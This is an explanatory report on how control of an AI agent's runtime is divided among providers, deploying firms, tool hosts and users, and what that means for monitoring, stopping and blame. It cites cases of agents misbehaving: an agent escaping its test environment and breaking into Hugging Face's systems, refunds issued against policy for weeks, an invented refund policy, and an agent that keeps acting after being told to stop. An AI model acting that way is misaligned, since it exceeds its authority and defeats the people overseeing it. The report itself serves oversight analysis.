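# Who is accountable for oversight when control of an AI agent's runtime is divided

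## What is an AI agent's runtime, and who controls its parts?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as looking up an order, editing a file or making a payment. The agent's runtime is everything that operates while it works: the calls to the model, the loop that repeats them, the instructions, memory, tools, credentials and logs. Different parties usually control different parts of the runtime. One company hosts the model, another writes the instructions and connects the tools, and a bank or card processor handles the payment. If the agent does damage, one party may have been responsible for monitoring it, another may have been able to stop it, and a third may have to pay for the damage.

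Take a retailer whose support agent can issue refunds. Such agents are already on sale. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) advertised agents for its customer service product that could process refunds "without requiring human intervention", and PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) shows Amazon's cloud division still adding to that product on 30 November 2026. The retailer in this example runs its own program but rents the model from a model provider, the company that hosts the model and answers the agent's calls to it. A payment company moves the money. The agent also keeps notes on each customer from one conversation to the next. Its refund rule is simple: under $500, and no more than 90 days after the order. (Both limits come from a sample rule in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar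 for securing agentic workflows*.)

### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The retailer's program gathers the text the model will need: the standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the stored notes on this customer, and the new message. It then sends this text to the model provider.

The model cannot open the retailer's order database. It returns a structured request that names a tool, here an order lookup, and supplies the input, an order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own". The retailer's program runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the provider. The model then returns another request, for a $40 refund. The program calls the payment company with the retailer's credential, and the payment company issues the refund. The program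 sends the confirmation to the model, which writes a reply to the customer. That reply contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

This loop, which engineers also call the harness, is the same in agents that do very different work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent and notes that one turn of a conversation can involve hundreds of tool calls; nobody approves most of them by hand.

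The refund has also left records in several places. The payment company has a record of the payment. The model provider may have the text of each model call, tied to the retailer's account, although Bolin mentions customers who have opted out of data retention. The retailer has a log of the whole sequence only if its engineers built one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "observability gap" for cases where each party sees only its own side of an agent's activity.

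The party that runs the loop can refuse a refund after the model requests it and before the request reaches the payment company. AWS recommends that firms treat the model as an untrusted actor and check every tool call outside it, because the model can affect the world only through the program that runs its requests. A check in that program can reject a $900 refund whatever the model has written. The other parties lack this power. The exception is tools that model providers run on their own servers, such as web search and code execution. Anthropic explains that several rounds of these calls can take place before the customer's program receives any response.

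### Three ways to divide the runtime

The retailer's agent is a firm-run agent, which means that the deploying firm (the organisation that configures the agent and puts it to use) operates the loop and calls a hosted model. The firm has to build and maintain everything around the model, which many firms would prefer not to do.

In the vendor-hosted service that Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes, the deploying firm defines the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the agent's loop on its own infrastructure. Anthropic also stores the session, a running log of every model call, tool call and result, which the firm can read through a console. Credentials are kept in a vault. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a separate proxy fetches them when a tool needs them, so neither the loop nor the code the model writes receives them. The firm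 can choose to run the tools on its own servers, but Anthropic still runs the loop.

A less obvious effect of hosting is that an agent's behaviour can change when nobody at the firm using it has changed anything. Anthropic adjusts the loop as its models change, which is convenient for the firm. Anthropic had added a workaround for one model's habit of rushing to finish long tasks, for example, then found it useless on the next model. Firms still have some ways to oversee their agents. *HGC* (2026), which reviewed the public documentation of four enterprise platforms, found that OpenAI's Workspace Agents offers approval gates and logs and that Salesforce's Agentforce lets customers export a trace of each session.

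A user-run agent may have no deploying firm. The user installs a program such as Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, which works on the user's files while calling a hosted model. OpenAI supplies default instructions that the user can replace, but its server sets the highest-priority message in every prompt. The user can also connect outside tools. Bolin writes that the program confines its own command-line tool, while outside tools are "responsible for enforcing their own guardrails". The operators of those tools can change what the tools offer during a conversation.

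| Part | Firm-run agent | Vendor-hosted agent | User-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Vendor, or a model provider that the vendor uses | Model provider |
| Loop | Deploying firm | Vendor | End user's machine, running a publisher's program |
| Instructions | Deploying firm | Deploying firm writes them; vendor stores and applies them | Publisher's defaults, which the end user can replace |
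| Memory | Deploying firm | Vendor stores it; deploying firm has whatever editing controls the vendor offers | End user's machine |
| Tools | Deploying firm's code; model provider for web search and the like; tool hosts | Vendor's servers or the firm's own; tool hosts | End user's machine; model provider for web search and the like; tool hosts |
| Credentials | Deploying firm | Vendor keeps them in a vault; the firm and its users supply them | End user |
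| Logs | Deploying firm for the loop; model provider for model calls; tool hosts for their own services | Vendor, with a view for the deploying firm; tool hosts for their own services | End user's machine for the loop; model provider for model calls; tool hosts for their own services |

A tool host is the company whose service the agent acts on, like the payment company in the refund example. The end user is the person who gives the agent a task or lets it use their accounts, like the retailer's customer with the broken kettle.

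Real products do not always fit these columns. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes model developers, system deployers and users. It gives the example of a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI serves the model and connects it to tools, while an outside developer writes the instructions and the interface. Both count as the system deployer, so a rule requiring "the deployer" to watch the assistant would not settle which of them has to do it.

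### Duty, accountability and liability

An *oversight duty* is an obligation to watch an agent and step in when it goes wrong. *Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Liability* is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A party can have any one of these without the other two.

Suppose the retailer's staff handbook requires a team leader to read the refund log every morning. The team leader has an oversight duty, but is not accountable for it in any useful sense if no manager ever asks whether they read the log. The handbook also gives customers no claim against the team leader.

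Someone can also be accountable for an agent without monitoring it or being liable for the harm it causes. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that every agent have a named owner, who writes down its purpose in one line and must renew it before an expiry date. At the retailer, the owner might be a product manager, while another department monitors the agent daily. If refunds go wrong, the product manager has to explain the choice of limits to the directors and could lose their job, but owes nobody compensation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also favours assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding a single decisive actor afterwards.

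Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy, and the airline refused to honour it until a tribunal ordered it to compensate the passenger, as Call Centre Helper's *What High-Profile AI Blunders Can Teach Us* recounts. The order made the airline liable but didn't establish who, if anyone, should have been checking the chatbot's answers. An airline could go on paying such claims for years without giving anyone that job. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making other businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented.

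The ability to oversee an agent is also separate from the duty to oversee it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing whose agent it was, Chocron and colleagues report. It found out only when its investigation met one that OpenAI had begun separately. Hugging Face plainly had some ability to stop the agent, but it would be odd to conclude that it had a duty to supervise OpenAI's experiments.

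Often so many parties could have prevented a mistake that their ability to do so gives little guidance about whose duty it was. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have trained it better, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the ability to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others, a small example of what scholars call the problem of many hands.

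Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, tries to derive responsibility directly from ability. Under Burgess's rule, each party is responsible for what it accepts. The model provider did not have to accept the prompt, the agent's integrator did not have to act on the model's reply, and the agent's owner carries the ultimate responsibility. The rule fits a firm-run agent well, since the retailer's program can decline a bad refund request. It fits a vendor-hosted agent less well, because the vendor's loop accepts the model's reply on behalf of a firm that may not learn of it until afterwards.

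Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on what the responsible party could foresee and what precautions it took. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, and users are in the reverse position. An owner who must answer for everything will therefore sometimes answer for a defect that only the developer could have known about.

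### What real oversight requires

Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, Reed and colleagues say that coherent accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control at the same time. For real oversight, then, a party must be able to see what the agent is doing and to stop it. It must also be answerable for the result because, as Shavit and colleagues argue, unless at least one person or organisation is accountable for each uncompensated harm, nobody has much reason to spend money on preventing it.

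Many agents seem to fail all of these. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough at best, but an unapproved agent is unlikely to have anyone watching it.

The retailer's agent has better oversight, with an owner, a log and an off switch. Then it starts refunding orders that are four or five months old, and the customers are pleased and don't complain. Something similar may already have happened. Todd, in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, relays a CNBC story about a support agent that approved refunds against company policy for weeks after one such refund earned a good review.

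The fault could lie in almost any part of the runtime. Perhaps the provider updated the model and the new version interprets the instructions more loosely, or someone at the retailer deleted the 90-day limit while tidying the text. Perhaps a supervisor once allowed a late refund as a favour and the agent saved it as a general rule. In that last case, the retailer can probably find and delete the rule. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that deployed products usually offer little control beyond this. They rarely show which earlier material a stored memory came from, or offer a way to reverse an outside action that the memory influenced. The retailer would still have to work out which refunds the rule had caused and try to recover the money.

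The payment company receives valid requests with a valid credential and has no reason to know about a 90-day rule. The model provider could stop the refunds by suspending the retailer's account, but that would also halt all the agent's other conversations, and the provider does not see the payments. The retailer could stop the late refunds within minutes by blocking them where its program calls the payment tool, and its directors will want to know why nobody did. If the finance department looks only at a monthly total, the refunds will continue until the end of the month.

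## What can each party see, and what can it stop?

On the first day of the late refunds, the retailer and the model provider each had enough information to notice them. The retailer's program had looked up the order date and sent the refund, and the model provider had received that date with the lookup result. The payment company could not tell that a refund was late because it did not know the 90-day rule.

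Chocron and colleagues set out these limits in a formal description of agents that call a hosted model. For each call, the provider receives some text, returns some text and ties both to a customer's account. It cannot see the tools, the machine that runs the loop, or any changes the customer's program made to the text before sending it. If the retailer's program issued a refund without reporting it to the model, the provider would never learn of it.

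Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-checking agent that floods another company's service with requests. The service's owner can see the flood, but not which provider answers the agent's model calls or whose account pays for them. The provider knows the account but can't see the flood. This is the observability gap, in which neither side can connect the behaviour to an account from its own records. The same gap exists with human attackers, and investigators can close it case by case by combining several companies' records. But agents may cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them.

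The description best fits an agent run by the firm. A vendor that hosts the whole agent can see more, though it may still not know whether the retailer wanted a particular refund. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the provider keeps a log of its calls for some time. They propose planting distinctive text for the agent to read and asking the provider to search for it. This fails if the provider has already deleted the text.

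### How long the records last

Providers keep records of model calls mainly to catch customers who break their usage rules. OpenAI logs calls by default and omits their content only for customers it has approved. Google logs prompts to most of its own cloud models only when an automated check finds something suspicious. Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers, has generally stored nothing, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

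Anthropic tightened its data retention rules on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, on every platform that offers them. AWS responded by blocking the first of these models on Bedrock until a customer opted in to data retention and sharing.

| Service, as documented in 2026 | Default | Option |
|---|---|---|
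| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Zero retention, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's API, most models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention, on request |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, every platform | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible organisations, Fable only |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Up to 90 days, suspicious prompts only | No such logging for customers with a master agreement |
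| Google Cloud, OpenAI's flagship models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention, with OpenAI's approval |
| Gemini Developer API | 55 days | Zero retention, with Google's approval |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude models older than Fable 5 | No storage, with limited exceptions for abuse | A mode that rules out storage altogether |

The 30-day retention figure for most Anthropic models comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* It may overstate what the company now holds, because the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists no retention of conversation content as the default for these models.

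A 30-day log may expire before anyone notices a mistake. If the first late refund went out on 1 October and the finance department reviewed October's total on 5 November, the log would no longer include the model call behind that refund. Google's records for the Gemini Developer API, which it allows itself to keep for 55 days, would still cover the call, but Google keeps them to catch misuse, not to help a retailer audit its refunds. Customers of that service can also keep their own logs. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these are on by default for many calls in projects created since 26 October 2026, and last up to 55 days unless the customer saves them elsewhere.

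Providers still keep some data under zero retention. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated checks that score text for signs of misuse, and may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

The setting also excludes many hosted agents, which cannot work without stored data. OpenAI keeps the state of agents on its agent service until the customer deletes it, and Anthropic does the same with session transcripts unless the customer hosts the agent. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists a seven-day retention period for Deep Research agent sessions. Customers cannot turn this storage off, but they can delete a session sooner. A firm that insists on zero retention will therefore often have to run the agent loop and keep the log itself.

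OpenAI also makes customers who choose zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. This is sensible because these customers can still read the conversations and OpenAI's staff cannot, but it works only if the customers read them.

Which company holds an agent's records can depend on the cloud platform. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model, and the model's developer has no access to the accounts where it runs. In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor for its own Claude models, and the customer sets retention separately for each Azure subscription. Two retailers using the same Claude model on different platforms could therefore have to ask different companies for the records after the same mistake.

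### Why firms want short records

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what the company heard from more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Many work under rules about who may read privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They have to notify their own customers and change contracts for each additional company that holds such data. These obligations are awkward to meet if an outside reviewer at a model provider might read the text.

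Individuals also have an interest in who can see an agent's records. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed what they call a traceability paradox. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic error needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients, and anyone with access could use it for another purpose. Even a refund conversation contains a name, an address and perhaps the customer's reason for not getting to the post office.

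The argument for longer records is that some problems can't be seen in a single call. Anthropic's example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a case closer to agent oversight, in which a system keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A check that examines one exchange and then discards it could miss both.

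OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a compromise. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, can keep the text on infrastructure the customer controls while automated systems look for patterns across many calls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, and the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced that September, can likewise keep the data in the customer's cloud account and send warnings directly to the customer's staff.

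Both designs protect privacy well and shift the work of review towards the deploying firm. Oddly, they also let OpenAI act against an account based on an alert that its own staff cannot check. The customer can check the alert, but that is little safeguard if the customer is the one misbehaving.

Neither system would likely catch the late refunds. Anthropic's monitors for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological capabilities, and for stolen credentials. A shop that gives refunds too generously doesn't violate any usage policy, so the provider may have the whole conversation in its log but no reason to examine it.

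### Reasoning, memory and credentials

The retailer has the best view of its agent, but it may not see the model's full reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or request a tool. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were giving customers a summary of their newest models' reasoning instead of the full text. If the model approved a five-month-old refund because of a remembered favour, the summary might not mention the favour.

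Companies that use agents want this material. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. The specialists often valued records of an agent's reasoning and tool use above ordinary logs of inputs and outputs, and 76.1 per cent of the executives rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in finding such demand. Jenkins and colleagues warn that explanations support oversight only if they are faithful to what the system did, which limits what fuller reasoning would give the retailer.

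Who controls an agent's memory depends on the product. With Anthropic's memory tool, the customer stores the memories and decides how long to keep them. Anthropic sees a memory only when the customer's program includes it in a model call, and cannot delete it. OpenAI's conversation service stores the history on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes it, and Google's Interactions API stores conversation state unless the customer switches storage off. If the agent has sent data to an outside tool, the tool's operator keeps its own copy under its own rules. Deleting the mistaken refund rule from one store may therefore leave a copy in another.

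Credentials matter more for stopping an agent than for watching it. The retailer's agent needs at least two: a key from the model provider to call the model, and a key from the payment company to move money. The retailer can cancel either key, and each issuer can cancel its own. Without the model key, the agent can't respond at all. If only the payment key is cancelled, the refunds stop, but the agent can still talk to customers and may keep promising them money. If the retailer's human staff issue refunds through the same key, they lose access too.

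Inside large firms, credentials can also hide who is acting. Elsayed and Jones found that agents usually run with the access rights of the employee who created them. A healthcare specialist gave the example of an employee with access to patient records who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no such access. The colleague can then get at the records through the agent. Because the request carries valid access rights, the records system may have no sign that the wrong person is asking, even when it is working correctly.

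### Three weak signals

Even when several parties notice warning signs, each may have too little evidence to act. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are misbehaving. The model provider, the payment company and the retailer can each detect one warning sign, and each sign is five times as likely to appear when an agent is misbehaving as when it is not.

Suppose 200 of 20,000 agents are misbehaving, and any one sign appears for half of them and a tenth of the others. The payment company sees its sign for 100 misbehaving agents and 1,980 innocent ones. An agent that shows the sign therefore has a 100 in 2,080 chance of misbehaving, or about 4.8 per cent.

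All three signs appear together for an eighth of the misbehaving agents, which is 25, and for a thousandth of the innocent ones, which is about 20. Now the chance is about 56 per cent. In terms of odds, each sign multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by five:

- One sign: 5 to 99, or 4.8 per cent.
- Two signs: 25 to 99, or 20 per cent.
- Three signs: 125 to 99, or 56 per cent.

If every party acts only when the probability of a problem is above 50 per cent, no party will act on its own sign alone, and neither will two parties that share their signs.

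This result depends heavily on the assumption that, among innocent agents, seeing one sign makes the others no more likely, and that the same holds among misbehaving agents. Real signs often share a cause. A January sale could lead to more refunds at the payment company, unusual conversations at the model provider and more complaints at the retailer, all without any fault in the agent. If the three signs always appear together, the second and third add no information and the chance stays at 4.8 per cent.

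A little overlap is enough to change the decision. To pass 50 per cent, the three signs together must multiply the odds by more than 99. If the first multiplies them by five and the others by only 4.4 each, the total is just under 97 and the chance is 49 per cent. A monitoring system that treated overlapping signs as independent would therefore raise false alarms with great confidence. (Overlap can also work the other way. Signs whose innocent explanations rarely occur together are worth more in combination than the simple multiplication suggests.)

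Pooling also misses 175 of the 200 misbehaving agents in this example, because most of them never show all three signs at once.

The 50 per cent rule is open to question, because how much evidence a party needs depends on how much damage its way of stopping the agent would do. A party that acted on a single sign would stop about 20 well-behaved agents for every misbehaving one. That error rate would be far too high for closing accounts, but it might be acceptable for holding one refund until a person has looked at it.

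### Who can stop what

Model providers have great power to stop agents but little ability to do so precisely. When Google finds suspicious prompts, its staff may ask the customer for an explanation. If abuse is repeated or severe, the customer can lose access to Google's agent platform or to its cloud services generally, so a retailer could lose other services along with its refund agent.

A provider can also halt agents for reasons unrelated to the agents' behavior. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users. Anthropic cited a US export control directive. Any firm running an agent on either model through AWS would have had to switch models or stop running the agent.

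Tool hosts and outsiders can act more narrowly, but only on requests to their own systems. The payment company can reject a refund, and the owner of the flooded service can block the price-checking agent's requests. Neither can stop the agent's loop, so the agent may try elsewhere. Hugging Face was in this position when it contained an attack by an agent it could not yet trace to OpenAI.

The end user's power to stop an agent varies more than any other party's. Someone running a coding agent on their own computer can close the program, but a customer asking a support agent about a broken kettle can only stop replying. That customer may be the first to know that a $40 refund was a mistake, but has a financial incentive not to report it.

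Only the retailer can block late refunds and leave everything else running, but it too can lose control once its agent deals with other companies' agents. One specialist told Elsayed and Jones they worried that a firm's agent might contact a third party's agent, which might have unauthorised access to a fourth or fifth party. Another asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" The retailer can cut its own connection, but that does not recall a request that another company's agent has already passed on.

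The switch and the information may not be enough. Jenkins and colleagues say that an overseer also needs the authority to act and a procedure for escalating problems. At the retailer, a support clerk who reads the conversations may notice a refund for a five-month-old kettle but have no right to change the refund tool. The engineer who could block such refunds in minutes never reads the conversations. Giving the clerk a named contact and a rule about when to call might be enough to connect them. The payment company would find it much harder to raise the same problem with the model provider, because it has no contract with the provider and may not know who the provider is.

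## Why is it hard to hold anyone to account when many parties contribute?

When the retailer's directors ask who is to blame for a month of late refunds, they may hear several reasonable excuses. The engineer was only tidying the instructions. The supervisor did one customer a favour and did not know the agent would save it as a rule. The finance department checked the monthly total, as it always had, and the model provider answered the requests it received.

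Governments faced this problem long before software companies did. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. This is known as the problem of many hands. Thompson thought that the two usual ways around it, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole, distorted the idea of responsibility.

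A chief executive who had barely heard of the refund agent could say they take responsibility for it and lose nothing. Blaming the whole retailer treats a cashier who never touched the agent the same as the engineer who edited its instructions. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) does not object to fining a company or making it pay compensation, but thinks it is a mistake to stop there. Individuals still have to make the changes that would prevent the next failure, and they have little reason to do so if nobody asks what they did about the last one.

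### The usual conditions for blame

Thompson proposes judging each person separately instead. On the usual view, someone is responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. (Philosophers still dispute the conditions, including whether responsibility requires free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* mentions.) Dividing an agent's runtime among several parties makes all three conditions harder to satisfy, though not equally.

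The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act. Suppose the engineer deleted the 90-day limit and the agent separately stored the supervisor's favour as a general rule, and that either mistake alone would have produced all the late refunds. Preventing just one mistake would not have stopped the refunds, because the other would still have produced them. Under this test, therefore, neither person caused the late refunds.

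Thompson corrects this with a test from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. Under this test, an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. Without the stored rule, the refunds would have depended on the engineer's deletion, and without the deletion, they would have depended on the supervisor's favour, so both acts count as causes. Without a correction like this, anyone in a large organisation could escape blame by showing that a colleague would have done the same thing.

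Failures of oversight can be easier to judge than the original mistakes. A date check in the retailer's program would have stopped every late refund, whatever the engineer and the supervisor had done, so its absence passes even the simple test. Even if investigators never learn why the agent went wrong, they may still be able to say what would have caught the error. But people are to blame for an omission only if they had some duty to act, and a passer-by had no duty to read the refund log. This is a good reason to assign the duty before anything goes wrong.

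Dividing control of a runtime probably undermines accountability most by limiting what each party knows about the risks. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may never learn of a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Sometimes the risk arises only when several suppliers' products interact in use. A slightly looser model and a slightly vague instruction might each be harmless until the retailer combines them.

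However, Thompson rejects ignorance as an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent, and does not require anyone to have foreseen the exact mistake. An oil executive who did not predict that a particular drilling crew would skip a particular procedure still has no excuse, because crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to skip procedures. By this standard, the retailer cannot say that nobody could have predicted a refund for a five-month-old kettle, because Air Canada's chatbot had already shown that such systems get refund rules wrong. A retailer that never built a log has an even weaker excuse, though the model provider has a better one if the retailer had insisted on zero retention.

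People who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their choices. The provider may have been unwilling to suspend a whole account over some late refunds. A small retailer may have had to accept the provider's standard contract, but it could still have required a person to approve refunds. Thompson asks investigators to work out what realistic alternatives each person had. Having few alternatives reduces a person's blame but doesn't necessarily remove it.

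Thompson accepts that even when investigators find everyone who did something wrong, there may be too little blame for the harm. If the agent issues 50 late refunds a day at $40 each, the retailer loses $60,000 in a 30-day month. Deleting a sentence, doing a favour and checking only a total are minor mistakes, and it would be harsh to hold any one person responsible for $60,000.

### A responsible group with no responsible members

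Ibo van de Poel and colleagues, who work on the ethics of engineering, define the problem of many hands more strictly. It occurs when a group is morally responsible for an outcome although none of its members is. This could easily happen at the retailer, where only the support clerk knew about the late refunds and only the engineer could block them. If neither was careless, neither is to blame, even though the retailer as a whole had both the knowledge and the power to act.

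The definition is harder to apply between companies. The clerk and the engineer work for one organisation, which could have told the clerk whom to call. The retailer, the model provider and the payment company have no common management, and they may not form a group that could be responsible for anything.

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome for which none of the individuals involved is responsible, whether or not the group is. They also describe fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The late refunds look more like fragmentation than a void. The engineer may be responsible for the missing limit, and the finance manager for the weeks that passed before anyone noticed, so the directors have people to question even though there is no single culprit.

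One reply to the whole problem is that a person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. Suppose the retailer had told both a team leader and a finance manager to read the refund log every morning, and both skipped it all month. Either could have stopped the refunds on the second day, so each is as blameworthy as if they had been the only one told to read the log.

This seems right, and it means that responsibility need not shrink as the number of contributors grows. It does not help with the clerk and the engineer, because each person must still meet the conditions for blame to be fully responsible. The retailer can recover its $60,000 only once, so a court may have to divide the financial liability even if the blame cannot be divided.

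### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in a 1996 essay that named four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated all four for machine learning.

Even within one company, software is the work of many people, and no single person makes all the decisions. The company's engineers also use components that others wrote, and the finished program depends on other systems and on hardware that may be faulty. Machine learning adds more contributors, because developers often start from a model that somebody else trained, and many people contributed to that model too.

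Calling an error a "bug" can make it seem unavoidable and nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that tests show to be 94 per cent accurate. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe the six wrong results in every hundred as expected, even though somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough for release. What counts as unavoidable also changes, because leaving an error in becomes careless once a new testing tool can catch it.

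Computers make convenient scapegoats because they take over tasks that people used to be responsible for. A manager who found that a clerk had approved hundreds of late refunds would ask who trained and supervised the clerk. If an AI agent approved them and the manager says "the agent did it", those questions may never come up.

The software industry habitually claims strong property rights in its products while using licence terms to deny responsibility for what they do, a practice called ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues add that some suppliers refuse independent audits because their systems are trade secrets. A customer can therefore bear the loss without being able to find out what caused it.

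Finding the right person is only part of accountability. Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's argument with the political scientist Mark Bovens's work on accountability in public organisations. For Bovens, an actor is accountable only if there is a forum, meaning someone entitled to demand an explanation and judge it.

The team leader has to answer to the retailer's directors, but the companies may not have to answer to one another in the same way. The directors can ask the model provider for an explanation, but the provider may owe them only what its contract promises, and the payment company doesn't even have a contract. Even with a complete record of who did what, nobody might be obliged to explain it.

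### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Some failures would be hard to attribute even if one company controlled everything. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains the argument that manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that acts unpredictably is partly outside its manufacturer's control, so society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

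The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands need different remedies. If the retailer trained its own model and moved its own money, it would not need a provider or a payment company, but its agent might still surprise it. A refund program that follows fixed rules could be predictable and still have so many authors that nobody knows who removed a limit. AI agents can have both problems. Krook notes that an agent's behaviour may depend on the developer's instructions, the user's request, text the model generated earlier and its tools' output.

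Thompson's standard for ignorance narrows the gap considerably. A developer who cannot predict an agent's next action may still know that agents sometimes break their instructions. As examples accumulate, it becomes less plausible that nobody could have taken precautions. Krook also proposes making users strictly liable for crimes that result from commonly known risks, rather than treating the gap as a reason to excuse everyone. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so the law can impose it even where blame is uncertain.

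Sometimes the wrong person is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system's reputation. At the retailer, the support clerk is the obvious person to be blamed in this way.

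Cooper and colleagues describe similar treatment of users, who may be blamed for misusing a product whose interface or instructions misled them. They give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example. An essay on AIhub argues that Elish's idea overlooks the work such people do before anything fails. If the clerk quietly corrects twenty bad refunds a week, the retailer may credit the agent with being reliable. That would be unfair to the clerk and would hide the evidence that the agent needs closer oversight.

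Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, finds the reverse pattern in the safety frameworks that AI developers write for their own models, where the blame falls on the machine. When a developer says that a model "went rogue", the explanation leaves out the people who chose its data, ranked its answers and wrote its principles. Singhal points out that a flaw in the data, rankings or principles can reach every copy of the model at once, whereas in most institutions one person has a chance to catch another's mistake.

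The people who wrote the text in a model's training data contributed to its behaviour, but most of them neither knew about the model nor could have changed it. Singhal accepts that people should answer according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that standard, the staff who set a model's safety thresholds are much more accountable than the people who wrote its training text.

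### From one organisation to a supply chain

Thompson's officials worked for the same government, but AI systems can involve separate organisations. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that these systems increasingly depend on several organisations, each of which keeps control of the component it supplies. The organisations may not have decided to work together, and may not even know about each other. In one of the paper's examples, a company sold universities exam-monitoring software that used Amazon's facial recognition service. A student who challenges a wrong identification may know only about the university.

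Each company can see only part of the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call its accountability horizon. It may know little about companies only one or two steps away. The chain also changes as suppliers revise their services, so a map of it may be out of date within months. A few large providers hold important positions in many chains, which gives them influence over customers in very different industries.

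These features create problems for lawmakers as well as investigators. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, most proposed rules for algorithms assume that some entity has the power to control the system. Cobbe and colleagues challenge that assumption, but they don't rule out holding a single organisation to account. The retailer that runs its own loop may well be the right one to hold to account for the late refunds.

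The way engineers see their jobs also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many recognised that their systems could do harm but thought someone else in the chain should deal with it. One compared the work to making a machine that makes pipe, which a customer might use for gun barrels.

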